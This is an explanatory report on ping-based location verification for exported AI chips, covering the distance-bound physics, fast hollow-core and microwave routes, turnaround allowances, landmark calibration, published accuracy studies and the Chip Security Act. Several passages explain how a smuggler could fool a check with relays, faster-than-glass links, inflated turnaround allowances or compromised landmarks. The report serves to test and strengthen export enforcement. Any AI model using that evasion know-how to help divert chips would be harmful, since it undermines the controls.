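# Testing whether delay-based location checks on AI chips can be fooled

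## What is delay-based location verification, and why is it proposed for AI chips?

Delay-based location verification checks where a computer chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Many authors call the method ping-based location verification, where a "ping" is a short message sent only to measure the time until the answer.

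Delay-based location verification is proposed for AI chips because of US export controls. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. BIS can examine an export before it happens, but has far less information about the chip once it is abroad.

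### Chip diversion

A chip is diverted when it reaches a buyer or country that the export rules exclude. In an October 2026 interview with Emily Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why diversion is easy. First, US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made outside the United States, which leaves US law enforcement few chances to intervene. Second, the designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

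AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, described routes into China that were still active, including university purchases and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

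Nobody knows how many chips are diverted in total. Tavenner gives one estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with the combined computing power of one to two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Indictments and press investigations have exposed a little over ten schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Researchers have built statistical models from these cases, but they must assume how much smuggling stays hidden. Feldgoise gave 50% and 90% as examples. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden and ten times as much if 90% is, so the same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of five.

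BIS can send inspectors, but its budget is small and smugglers can prepare for a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas of servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. A secret key inside a working chip is much harder to copy than a sticker, which is a good part of the appeal of a check that relies on the chip itself.

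### One check, step by step

The verifier is whoever runs the check and decides whether to accept the chip's claimed location. It operates landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. The chip needs a device key, a secret cryptographic key that exists only in that chip. Advanced AI chips already hold such keys and use them for attestation, which means signing statements about the chip's identity and the software it runs. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect that manufacturers could add the location check through a firmware update.

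Suppose that a chip's papers place it in a data centre in Malaysia. A check then runs as follows.

1. A landmark generates a random number, notes the time on its own clock and sends the number to the chip. This is the challenge. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old answer and play it back.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends the signature back, together with an attestation if the verifier wants one. The time that the chip and its host computer spend on this is the turnaround time.
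3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The time between sending and receiving is the round-trip time. It covers the journey out, the turnaround and the journey back. Only the landmark's clock counts here, because a time reported from the chip's end would come from equipment in the owner's hands.
4. The landmark repeats the exchange with new challenges. Congestion and detours lengthen a journey, but nothing shortens it below the time that light needs. The fastest reply is therefore the most informative one.
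5. The verifier converts that fastest time into a distance bound, the greatest distance at which a chip could have replied so soon. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds, half of them for each direction, means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, even if the turnaround took no time at all.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. The verifier can also compute a location estimate, the most likely position given all the round-trip times. An estimate can be wrong. A distance bound holds as long as the clock is honest and the key is still in the chip.
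7. The verifier compares the result with the claimed location and accepts or refuses. Honest replies vary in speed, so it has to leave some slack. The gap between the slowest reply it accepts and the fastest honest reply is the timing tolerance.

Delay-based verification works only when the chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it therefore can't detect a diversion while the chip is in a shipping crate or warehouse. Someone must also let the chip reply. In their version, BIS asks the exporter or end user to start the check. A missing reply also counts as a result. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists chips that never report, or that stop reporting, among those that regulators should treat as suspicious.

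According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a delay-based check does not reveal a chip's exact location or the data the chip processes.

Satellite positioning and internet-address lookup are more familiar than delay-based checks but easier to fake. A satellite receiver calculates and reports its own position, and IAPS estimates that spoofing one can cost as little as $200. Satellite signals also penetrate data-centre walls poorly. Address lookup infers a device's location from the networks it connects through, so it relies on public protocols and infrastructure that IAPS considers insecure.

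### Three different claims

A verifier may want to show that a chip is at a particular site, that it is not in a particular country, or that it has moved. People in the debate often group all three claims together as "tracking", although timing supports some of them much better than others.

IAPS put the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The methods therefore cannot confirm that a chip is at a specific site, because they cannot distinguish a chip in the declared data centre from one in a warehouse across town. Timing can still support an entry in a register of chips, which would record that the owner has declared a site and that the timing of the chip's replies is compatible with it.

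Showing that a chip is not in a particular country is much easier than showing where it is. One fast reply to a well-placed landmark can be enough, because it places the chip within a circle around the landmark that does not reach that country. In the Malaysian example, which comes from Erich Grunewald's explanation to Transformer, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the intended buyer. IAPS called this narrower task the Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem and thought a solution was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, whereas it saw several unresolved issues with general geolocation. A slow reply, however, does not show that the chip is in China, since a poor connection in Malaysia could produce the same delay.

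To detect whether a chip has moved, the verifier compares the chip's round-trip times with its earlier ones. A sudden jump is little more than a reason to look closer, because the data centre may have changed its connections or traffic may have shifted elsewhere in the network, as IAPS conceded. Steady times are also weak evidence that the chip has stayed in place, since it could have moved somewhere with the same delay.

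For export control the claim about the country matters most, and the bill before the US Congress is written around it.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment.

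The Chip Security Act does not require delay-based verification. Its definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and expressly includes periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, counts about four options and says Commerce could choose any one of them. Avellar and Grunewald quote a passage of the bill that calls for "mechanisms that implement location verification", but they too conclude only that the delay-based method *could* be used. The Act would also not require anyone to switch off a chip that fails a check. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a clause saying the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The chip would keep running after a failed check, but investigators would have a lead.

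The Chip Security Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate version was set to include the Act and two other export-control bills. In November, Reuters still described this as a "possible inclusion" in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that Scott's approval was the last one outstanding and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed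 to the inclusion. The text of the package was not yet public on 4 December, and as of 5 December 2026 the Act is not yet law.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that the reaction from Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

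Neither statement is strong evidence, since one came from a trade association arguing against a burden on its members and the other from a cosponsor recalling a conversation that helps the bill. The two statements may not contradict each other. MIT Technology Review reads the draft as accepting facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, and a company can truthfully say that it could manage one of these without claiming that it could manage the others. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia said it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which makes it harder to maintain that no form of location check is possible. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a broader criticism, that the bill does not fit the technical realities of how companies build, deploy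 and move chips.

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They support the method with reservations. They say location verification would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. They consider a central ping-based system the most robust arrangement, with physical inspections to follow up its findings and a certified third party running the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. They would begin with a trial period in which companies choose their own method. But they also warn of "significant shortcomings" that limit the net value of any such system and that they believe have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the amount of smuggling the added cost would deter is "unknowable".

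CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated the cost of ping-based checks and physical inspections in each, and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. This is plausible because inspectors must travel to each site, while Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the comparison depends on how many diverted chips ping-based checks actually catch, and that number would fall if smugglers learned to pass the checks cheaply.

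### A demonstration and a motivated owner

An engineer can demonstrate the method with a working chip, one or two landmarks and a cooperative owner. The demonstration succeeds if the chip returns valid signatures and the round-trip times grow with distance. Repeating it enough times also gives the false rejection rate, the share of checks in which the verifier rejects a chip that is where its owner says it is. This rate matters because a system that often accuses honest customers will not stay in use for long.

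A smuggler has the chip, the host computer and the local network, and can prepare for the check. A relay, meaning equipment that forwards the challenge to the real chip somewhere else and returns its reply, might add too little delay for the verifier to notice. A stand-in, meaning a different device near the landmark, might answer in the chip's name if it had obtained the key. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based verification as high, but state that malicious actors can evade it by manipulating the delays or gaining control of a landmark. IAPS similarly expected the method to dissuade most adversaries, but thought that moderately and highly advanced ones could still manipulate it.

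Some chip owners could afford engineers and equipment to fool a location check. The chips in the Russian case were worth about $37,500 each, so the owner of a thousand-chip cluster would have more than $37 million at stake.

An evaluator needs the false acceptance rate, which is the share of checks on displaced chips that the verifier accepts. The rate is meaningful only for a stated attack and distance, because a system that catches every relay from 3,000 kilometres away may miss most of those from 300. Trials with chips at their declared locations cannot measure it, however many are run, because nobody in them is trying to cheat.

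## How far away can a chip be, given the delay of its reply?

A reply can't arrive before the signal has had time to reach the chip and come back. Let d be the straight-line distance between landmark and chip, v the speed of the fastest possible signal, and t the shortest turnaround time that the chip and its host could manage. The challenge needs at least d/v to get there, the chip needs at least t to answer, and the answer needs at least d/v to return. The round-trip time (RTT) therefore satisfies

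RTT ≥ 2d/v + t

and solving for d gives the distance bound:

d ≤ v × (RTT − t) / 2

The landmark measures only the RTT. The verifier has to choose v and t, and a wrong choice of either can make the bound false.

Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore corresponds to 100 km of distance, because the signal covers the distance twice. At the vacuum speed of about 300 km per millisecond, each millisecond corresponds to 150 km.

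The bound holds even if the two directions are not equally fast. If the challenge takes a direct cable and the reply takes a detour, the RTT grows and the bound becomes looser.

### Why only fast replies count

An owner can lengthen the round trip by holding back the reply, sending it through a longer cable or keeping the host busy, but cannot bring it below 2d/v. For this reason, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which tested whether customers can check where a rented AI chip is, calls the round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a chip that is near or far.

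Slow replies are common even when nobody is cheating. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes over 200 ms can't rule out any location, even if the signal travels no faster than light in glass fibre.

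IAPS proposes a hard time limit. If a reply takes longer, the verifier treats the chip as possibly being in a restricted country. The formula gives the limit as 2D/v + t, where D is the distance from the landmark to the nearest point of that country. A smuggler then gains nothing by adding delay, which can only turn a pass into a failure. AI Frontiers notes that slowed replies would also leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. But an honest owner's chip also fails if a poor connection delays its reply past the limit.

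### How fast can the signal travel?

The formula holds only if no signal between landmark and chip can travel faster than v. For glass fibre, even the usual 200 kilometres per millisecond is slightly too low. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) puts the delay of glass at about 4.9 microseconds per kilometre, which is a speed of about 204 kilometres per millisecond. The difference is only 2%, but v should be rounded up because it is an upper bound.

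Dark fibre is installed but unused cable that an owner can lease privately. IAPS worries that it could make a chip appear closer than it is, because its signals avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. This is a problem for a location estimate that the verifier has calibrated on ordinary internet traffic. It does not break a distance bound, because the formula already assumes a perfectly straight and empty cable. A signal could break a bound computed for glass only by travelling through a faster medium.

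Hollow-core fibre carries light mainly through air. Saber and Jiang give its delay as about 3.3 microseconds per kilometre, a third less than that of glass fibre, and conclude that delay "becomes partly a design choice". In November 2026, Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* reported a test by China Telecom and two equipment makers in which a signal crossed 1,007.48 km in 3.43 ms. That is 294 km per millisecond, or 98% of the speed of light in a vacuum.

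Hollow-core fibre is also in commercial use, though on shorter routes. In December 2025, China Telecom announced a 110 km line between Dongguan, Shenzhen and Hong Kong with a delay of less than 1 ms, according to GMT8 Press' *China Telecom releases the first cross-border air-core optical fiber* (2025). If that figure is for a round trip over the whole line, ordinary glass fibre could not match it, because the same trip would take about 1.1 ms. TechSpot describes a trial over 206.5 km of live cross-border cable. Microsoft had more than 1,200 km in service and planned 15,000 km by late 2026, according to Saber and Jiang's *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026). Supply limits how quickly its use can grow. TechSpot reports that Amazon's cloud business wants more of the fibre than manufacturers can make.

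Trading firms built chains of microwave radio towers between Chicago and New Jersey because a few microseconds can decide who gets a trade. *A Bird’s Eye View of the World’s Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed these networks from public radio licences. As of April 2020, the fastest one covered 1,186 km in an estimated 3.962 ms one way, compared with a physical minimum of 3.955 ms. The estimate is based on the path's length and leaves out the time each tower needs to pass the signal on.

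The network's operator did measure an older figure, which includes that time. WatersTechnology's *Quincy* gives 3.982 ms one way from a server rack in Aurora, Illinois, to one in Carteret, New Jersey. Bhattacherjee and colleagues put the distance between the two data centres at 1,176 km, so the signal averaged 295 km per ms. This weakens one reassurance in the IAPS report, that switching from fibre to radio or laser and back might take too long for a smuggler to benefit. On the Aurora route, the switching, the towers and any detour together added about 0.06 ms each way.

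McKay Brothers, which sells such links, has since opened a route from Mahwah, New Jersey, to Markham, near Toronto. The two places are about 520 km apart, and Hedgeweek reports a one-way time of less than 1.754 ms.

The last column of the table shows the distance bound a verifier would compute for a chip at the far end of each route, using a speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond.

| Route | Distance | One-way time | Average speed | Bound at glass speed |
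|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow-core test link, China | 1,007 km of cable | 3.43 ms | 294 km/ms | 686 km |
| Microwave, Aurora to Carteret | 1,176 km | 3.982 ms | 295 km/ms | 796 km |
| Microwave, Mahwah to Markham | about 520 km | under 1.754 ms | about 297 km/ms | 351 km |

Each of these bounds would be false, because the circle stops about a third short of the chip. (For the test link, this assumes a straight cable.) At vacuum speed, all three would hold, but only narrowly.

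Laser links between satellites also carry signals at vacuum speed, but the signal must first climb to orbit and then come back down. For two points 1,000 km apart, the path through a satellite 550 km up is nearly 1,500 km long, and the signal takes about as long as it would in a straight glass cable. Satellites are therefore faster only over longer distances. Consumer services are much slower than physics allows. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) found a median round trip of 85 ms to a server in Helsinki, compared with 15 ms over the ground. Traffic to Oulu, another Finnish city, went by satellite to Frankfurt and then back north by cable.

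### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

IAPS illustrated the method in 2024 with two hypothetical chips, both bought by a Japanese company. One is in central Tokyo, where it should be, and the company has resold the other to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. IAPS took the delays from real average ping times between data centres in these cities. To convert them to distances, it used the speed of light in glass fibre and subtracted nothing for the chip's turnaround time.

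The Tokyo chip's signal takes 4.665 ms one way, so the chip is at most 4.665 ms × 200 km/ms = 933 km from Osaka. IAPS therefore considers it implausible that the chip is in China. The Shanghai chip's signal takes 24.24 ms, which gives a bound of 4,848 km. A circle with that radius contains Japan, Korea and most of China, so IAPS says further investigation is warranted.

If the calculation assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's maximum possible distance from Osaka grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km. The verifier can then no longer rule out Shanghai, which is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, even though the chip's location and reply delay haven't changed.

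The margin for ruling out China was thin even at the speed of light in glass. The eastern tip of Jilin province, near the border with Russia and North Korea, is closer to Osaka than Shanghai is, at about 960 km. The 933 km circle misses it by less than 30 km, and at the more exact speed of 204 kilometres per millisecond the gap shrinks to less than 10 km. A large AI data centre there may be unlikely, but a claim that the chip is "not in China" has to cover the whole country. Parts of North Korea are inside the circle at either speed. IAPS dismisses them because the country's internet connections are so poor, which is a sensible judgement but is not based on the timing.

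A landmark in Osaka can exclude all of China only if the chip's round trip takes less than about 9.6 ms, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in glass, or 6.4 ms, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. The Tokyo chip's round trip takes 9.33 ms if both directions are equally fast, which is about 0.3 ms under the glass limit and almost 3 ms over the vacuum limit. Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so a round trip through a straight glass cable would take 4 ms. The rest of the time goes to detours and equipment along the way.

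Many honest chips would have the same problem. After some experimenting with real ping times, IAPS thought that assuming the vacuum speed might fail honest chips "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This is a rough impression, not a measured false rejection rate, and IAPS reports no sample size. The share would depend heavily on how far the landmarks are from the chips and from the restricted border. With a landmark in Tokyo, which IAPS left out for the exercise, a 2 ms reply would place the chip within 300 km of that landmark even at vacuum speed.

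The slower speed carries the opposite risk. On a straight cable as fast as the Chinese hollow-core link, a signal from Shanghai would reach Osaka in 4.63 ms, slightly sooner than the real signal from Tokyo. A verifier using the glass speed would place the Shanghai chip within 926 km of Osaka and conclude that it was not in China. Building such a route would be a large project, because the cable would have to run almost straight under the East China Sea and be several times as long as the commercial cross-border line at Shenzhen. A microwave link would be no easier over open water, since the fastest Chicago network needed 25 towers to cover a similar distance on land.

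In 2024 IAPS preferred the glass speed and said that verifiers could switch to the vacuum speed if faster routes became a more serious concern. The case for switching is stronger now that hollow-core fibre has become a commercial product, at least where a chip and a landmark could be joined over land. A verifier can also compute both bounds from the same reply. If a chip passes at vacuum speed, it is outside the restricted country whatever equipment its owner has. If it passes only at glass speed, the verifier has to rule out a faster route before concluding that it is outside.

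### How much turnaround time to subtract

If the verifier sets the turnaround time t to zero, the bound stays true but is too wide by 150 km for each millisecond of actual turnaround, at vacuum speed. Subtracting an allowance for turnaround makes the circle smaller, but the allowance must not exceed the fastest turnaround the chip could achieve, because the chip could then be outside the circle.

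Suppose that the 9.33 ms in the Tokyo example were the round-trip time of a signed reply. At the speed of light in a vacuum, with no time subtracted for turnaround, the bound is 1,400 km and the chip fails. If the verifier allows 3 ms for turnaround, the bound falls to 950 km and the chip passes, since the nearest part of China is 960 km away. The allowance is correct if no chip of that type can reply in less than 3 ms. But if the owner can cut the turnaround to 1 ms, the true bound is 1,250 km. The verifier has then subtracted 2 ms too much, which makes its bound 300 km too short, and has accepted a chip that could be in Jilin or Shandong province.

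The verifier should therefore subtract the shortest turnaround time the owner could achieve, not the typical one. The average turnaround time over a thousand replies on a test bench is too long, because many of those replies were faster. Even the fastest of the thousand is safe only if the owner can't do better with a faster host, a different network card or an idle chip. If the verifier subtracts more than the shortest achievable time, the owner can use the difference to hide a relay, just as they can use slack in the verifier's time limit.

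A verifier who doesn't know the minimum should subtract only what it can justify, which may be nothing. Adding 300 km to the chip's maximum possible distance hardly matters if the chip is thousands of kilometres from any restricted border, but it can decide the result for a chip in Japan or South Korea.

### Combining several landmarks

When several landmarks time the same chip, adding another can shrink the area where their circles overlap but never enlarge it. A slow reply leaves that area unchanged because its circle is large enough to contain all of it.

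A verifier can reject a claimed location with a single circle that excludes it. To show that a chip is not in China, the verifier must exclude every point in China, though different circles can exclude different points. A landmark in Sendai, in northern Japan, could help with the Tokyo chip. Sendai is about 1,900 km from Shanghai, so at vacuum speed any reply within 12 ms would exclude Shanghai, which the circle around Osaka did not. The tip of Jilin is a little under 1,000 km from Sendai, so excluding it would require a reply within about 6.5 ms or another landmark.

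Alpay and Alpay tried the method on rented machines containing AI chips, using public servers as landmarks. They assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in glass and subtracted nothing for the time the machine takes to reply. The landmarks timed ordinary network replies, which the chip did not sign, so the results show how tightly network delay can limit a machine's possible location but don't test a full check.

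In one run, the provider said the machine was in Sofia, and 30 of 48 landmarks produced a usable time. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was enough to rule out nine distant sites, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik. For another machine, with an Nvidia B200 chip, Alpay and Alpay used a much denser set of 169 landmarks. The nearest landmark recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which gives a radius of 79 km, and the circles excluded all 11 false sites tested. For a third machine, with an older V100 chip and no landmark as close, the smallest radius was 298 km.

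Alpay and Alpay call the glass speed conservative because real paths are slower, which is true of ordinary connections but not of the routes in the table above. Using the vacuum speed is safer, but it would increase the radius by about 40 km when a landmark is close (from 79 km to about 118 km for the B200) and by almost 1,600 km when the nearest useful landmark is far away (from 3,168 km to 4,752 km).

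One of the 169 landmarks reported a time of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. Its operator had probably registered the wrong location. A single landmark like this can leave the circles with no common overlap, or with one that excludes the chip's true location. Alpay and Alpay looked for the location consistent with the most landmarks and discarded the one that didn't fit. This is reasonable with volunteers' servers, but the result then depends on most of the landmarks having correct registered locations.

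## How accurate is the method on real networks, and where must the landmarks stand?

On the internet, a reply almost always takes longer than physics requires, and the extra time widens the distance bound. A check's accuracy therefore depends mainly on how directly the chip is connected to the nearest landmark.

### Where the extra time comes from

Cables rarely run straight, and traffic doesn't always take the shortest cable. IAPS gives the example of a packet, a small block of data, that travels from Moscow to a web server in New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It covers 11,050 km, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. If the reply takes the same route back, the detour adds about 35 ms to the round trip.

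Many detours have commercial causes. The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks, which exchange traffic only where their owners have agreed to. Traffic between two machines in the same city may therefore pass through another city. In a later proposal for building a location check, IAPS warns that providers in regions with less developed infrastructure may even send domestic traffic through another country.

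Routers also hold packets in a queue when a link is busy, and the equipment at the end of the route adds its own delay. IAPS points out that most AI chips can't run the check's network protocol themselves, so the host's main processor has to pass the messages on. Some machines don't answer ordinary pings. The rented B200 that Alpay and Alpay tested didn't, so they had to time its response on an open network port instead.

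Fixed delays at either end of a connection affect the measured speed most over short distances, where they make up a larger share of the travel time. Kohls and Diaz (2022) timed pings between servers in 16 places and 6,042 servers of the Tor anonymity network for *VerLoc*, a system for checking where servers are. Signals travelled faster on average over long distances than over short ones, and their speeds varied less. This is a problem for checks near a border, which need precise results over short distances.

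### Keeping the fastest reply

Keeping the fastest of many replies removes temporary delays, such as a brief queue, but not constant ones, such as a detour through Munich that every packet takes. Kohls and Diaz used 200 pings for each pair of machines. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) used 20 in *BFT-PoLoc*, a similar system built for blockchain networks, and IAPS suggests the same number for AI chips. Sending 200 pings to each of 40 landmarks adds up to 8,000 pings, a load that Kohls and Diaz consider negligible.

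IAPS also proposes comparing results over several hours or days before flagging a chip. This protects honest owners from being flagged because of temporary congestion or faults, but doesn't help those whose provider always uses an indirect route.

### How landmarks calibrate by timing one another

Lasting detours are harder to remove, but landmarks can measure how large they usually are. The landmarks' locations are known, so each one can measure round-trip times to the others and plot them against distance. This gives a calibration curve that converts a round-trip time into a distance.

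In one of Sheng and colleagues' plots, servers that replied in 30 ms were between about 400 and 1,500 km away. At the speed of light in glass, the distance bound for a 30 ms reply is 3,000 km. A verifier that trusts the plot can use 1,500 km instead, which halves the radius of the circle.

Constraint-based geolocation, a 2004 method that many later systems build on, fits a straight line for each landmark. According to Sheng and colleagues, the line gives the greatest possible distance to another landmark for a given delay. They replaced the line with a curve that follows the farthest servers at each delay more closely and never falls as the delay grows.

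The accuracy of such a curve depends on the servers used to make it. Sheng and colleagues started with servers within 2,000 km of a landmark, the slowest of which replied in about 65 ms. They then noticed that some servers farther away had replied faster than that. Leaving these out would have made the curve too low and the circles too small, so they added them, including some as far as 3,500 km away.

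IAPS would draw the curve so that about 95% of the measured points lie below it. The other 5% are servers farther away than the curve allows, so the verifier's circle would have excluded their true locations. A calibrated circle therefore doesn't guarantee a maximum distance, and a chip with its own direct cable could be well outside it.

### From circles to a location estimate

Constraint-based geolocation draws a calibrated circle around each landmark and places the target somewhere in the overlap. If the verifier needs a single point, it can use the middle of the overlap.

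VerLoc instead searches for the position that best fits all the round-trip times. Kohls and Diaz first used their Tor measurements to work out how fast signals usually travel over each distance. The program then works as follows:

1. It guesses a position for the target and calculates the distance from there to every landmark.
2. It converts each measured round-trip time into the distance that is typical for such a time.
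3. It compares the two sets of distances and moves the guess in the direction that makes them agree better.
4. It repeats this until no small move improves the fit.

The quantity it minimises is a weighted root-mean-square error:

error(x) = √( (1/R) × Σ [ wⱼ × (dist(x, rⱼ) − gⱼ) ]² )

Here x is the guessed position, R is the number of landmarks, rⱼ is the position of landmark j, and gⱼ is the typical distance for the travel time landmark j measured. The weight wⱼ accounts for how much travel times usually vary at that distance.

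Because the differences are squared, a reply counts against a position whether it came too early or too late. With a distance bound, only an early reply can exclude a position. Suppose signals on some network typically cover 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time, and a chip 400 km from the landmark replies in 8 ms. The estimated distance is 400 km, which is correct, and the distance bound at vacuum speed is 1,200 km. If the provider then changes the route and the reply takes 12 ms, the estimate rises to 600 km, which is 200 km too high. The bound rises to 1,800 km, which is less useful but still true. If the owner instead gets a very direct cable and the reply takes 4.5 ms, the estimate falls to 225 km, which is too low, but the bound of 675 km still holds.

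With many landmarks, some of these errors cancel out, unless all the traffic passes through the same slow link near the chip. In that case, every landmark measures too long a delay.

VerLoc can also name the country a server is in. It divides the overlap of the circles into a grid, scores each grid point by how well it fits the measured times, and picks the country with the highest total score. This is the wrong test for export control, because the verifier needs to exclude Russia altogether, and a chip that is "most probably in Poland" could still have a considerable chance of being in Russia.

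### What the studies measured

Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. The table gives the main results and the number of landmarks used for each. In VerLoc, the landmarks are other servers in the same network, which measure delays to one another.

| Study | Targets | Landmarks | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohls and Diaz, simulation | 1,000 simulated servers in 15 European countries | about 80 or more per server | Distance from the estimate to the true position | Median 103 km, mean 122 km |
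| Kohls and Diaz, field test | 943 servers in Europe | 40 or 80 per server | Distance from the estimate to the town the operator named | Median 60 km, mean 178 km |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 devices in the US | 22 | Greatest possible distance from the claimed position | Under 100 km for about 20%, under 1,000 km for about 80% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 devices in the US | 37 | As above | Under 100 km for about 25%, under 1,000 km for about 85% |
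| Sheng and colleagues | 450 devices in the US | 450 | As above | Under 100 km for about 45%, under 1,000 km for about 95% |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | One rented machine | 168 worldwide | Smallest distance bound at glass speed | 79 km |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | One rented machine | 167 worldwide | As above | 298 km |

Kohls and Diaz ran their field test on Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing messages through many servers. The median error was lower than in the simulation, and they describe the field results as better, but the mean error was higher because a minority of servers had very large errors. Some of the measured error may come from the locations used for comparison, because server operators had typed in the name of their town and some may have given the wrong one.

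Sheng and colleagues used a stricter measure, which they call uncertainty: the farthest a device could be from its claimed position according to the calibrated circles. Their targets were RIPE Atlas devices, small measurement instruments that volunteers connect to the internet. Many of these are in homes and offices, so uncertainty might be lower for chips in a well-connected data centre.

Increasing the number of landmarks twelvefold, from 37 to 450, raised the share of devices with an uncertainty under 100 km only from about 25% to 45%. Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of internet providers among the landmarks, which makes it more likely that one landmark has a good connection to the device.

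Calibration greatly reduced the uncertainty in device locations. With 450 landmarks in and around the United States, about 95% of honest devices had an uncertainty below 1,000 km using the calibrated curve, compared with about 85% using the straight line of constraint-based geolocation and about 67% using plain glass speed. For about a third of honest devices, a verifier relying on glass speed alone could not rule out a location more than 1,000 km from the true one. That share would be higher at vacuum speed.

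Sheng and colleagues propose to reject any location claim with an uncertainty above 1,000 km. This limit would have rejected about 5% of honest owners' devices when the system used 450 landmarks, 15% when it used 37 and 20% when it used 22. A second attempt would probably not correct these rejections, since a device with a poor connection today is likely to have one tomorrow.

The bounds for Alpay and Alpay's two machines differ almost fourfold, despite nearly equal numbers of landmarks, because only the B200 had a landmark so close. Alpay and Alpay also computed the best-fitting position for each machine, which was within 44 km of where the provider said the B200 was and within 270 km of where it said the V100 was. Each machine was tested at only one site.

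Shorter distances appear in the policy debate. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety puts it at about 50 miles (80 km). To establish that a chip is within 32 km, a landmark would need a reply within 0.32 ms if it assumes signals travel at the speed of light in glass, or 0.21 ms if it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum. Those limits include any turnaround time that the landmark can't justify subtracting. Such a reply is conceivable if the landmark is in the same city and has a very direct connection. A location estimate with a typical error of 32 km is easier to achieve, but some chips will be farther than that from their estimated positions.

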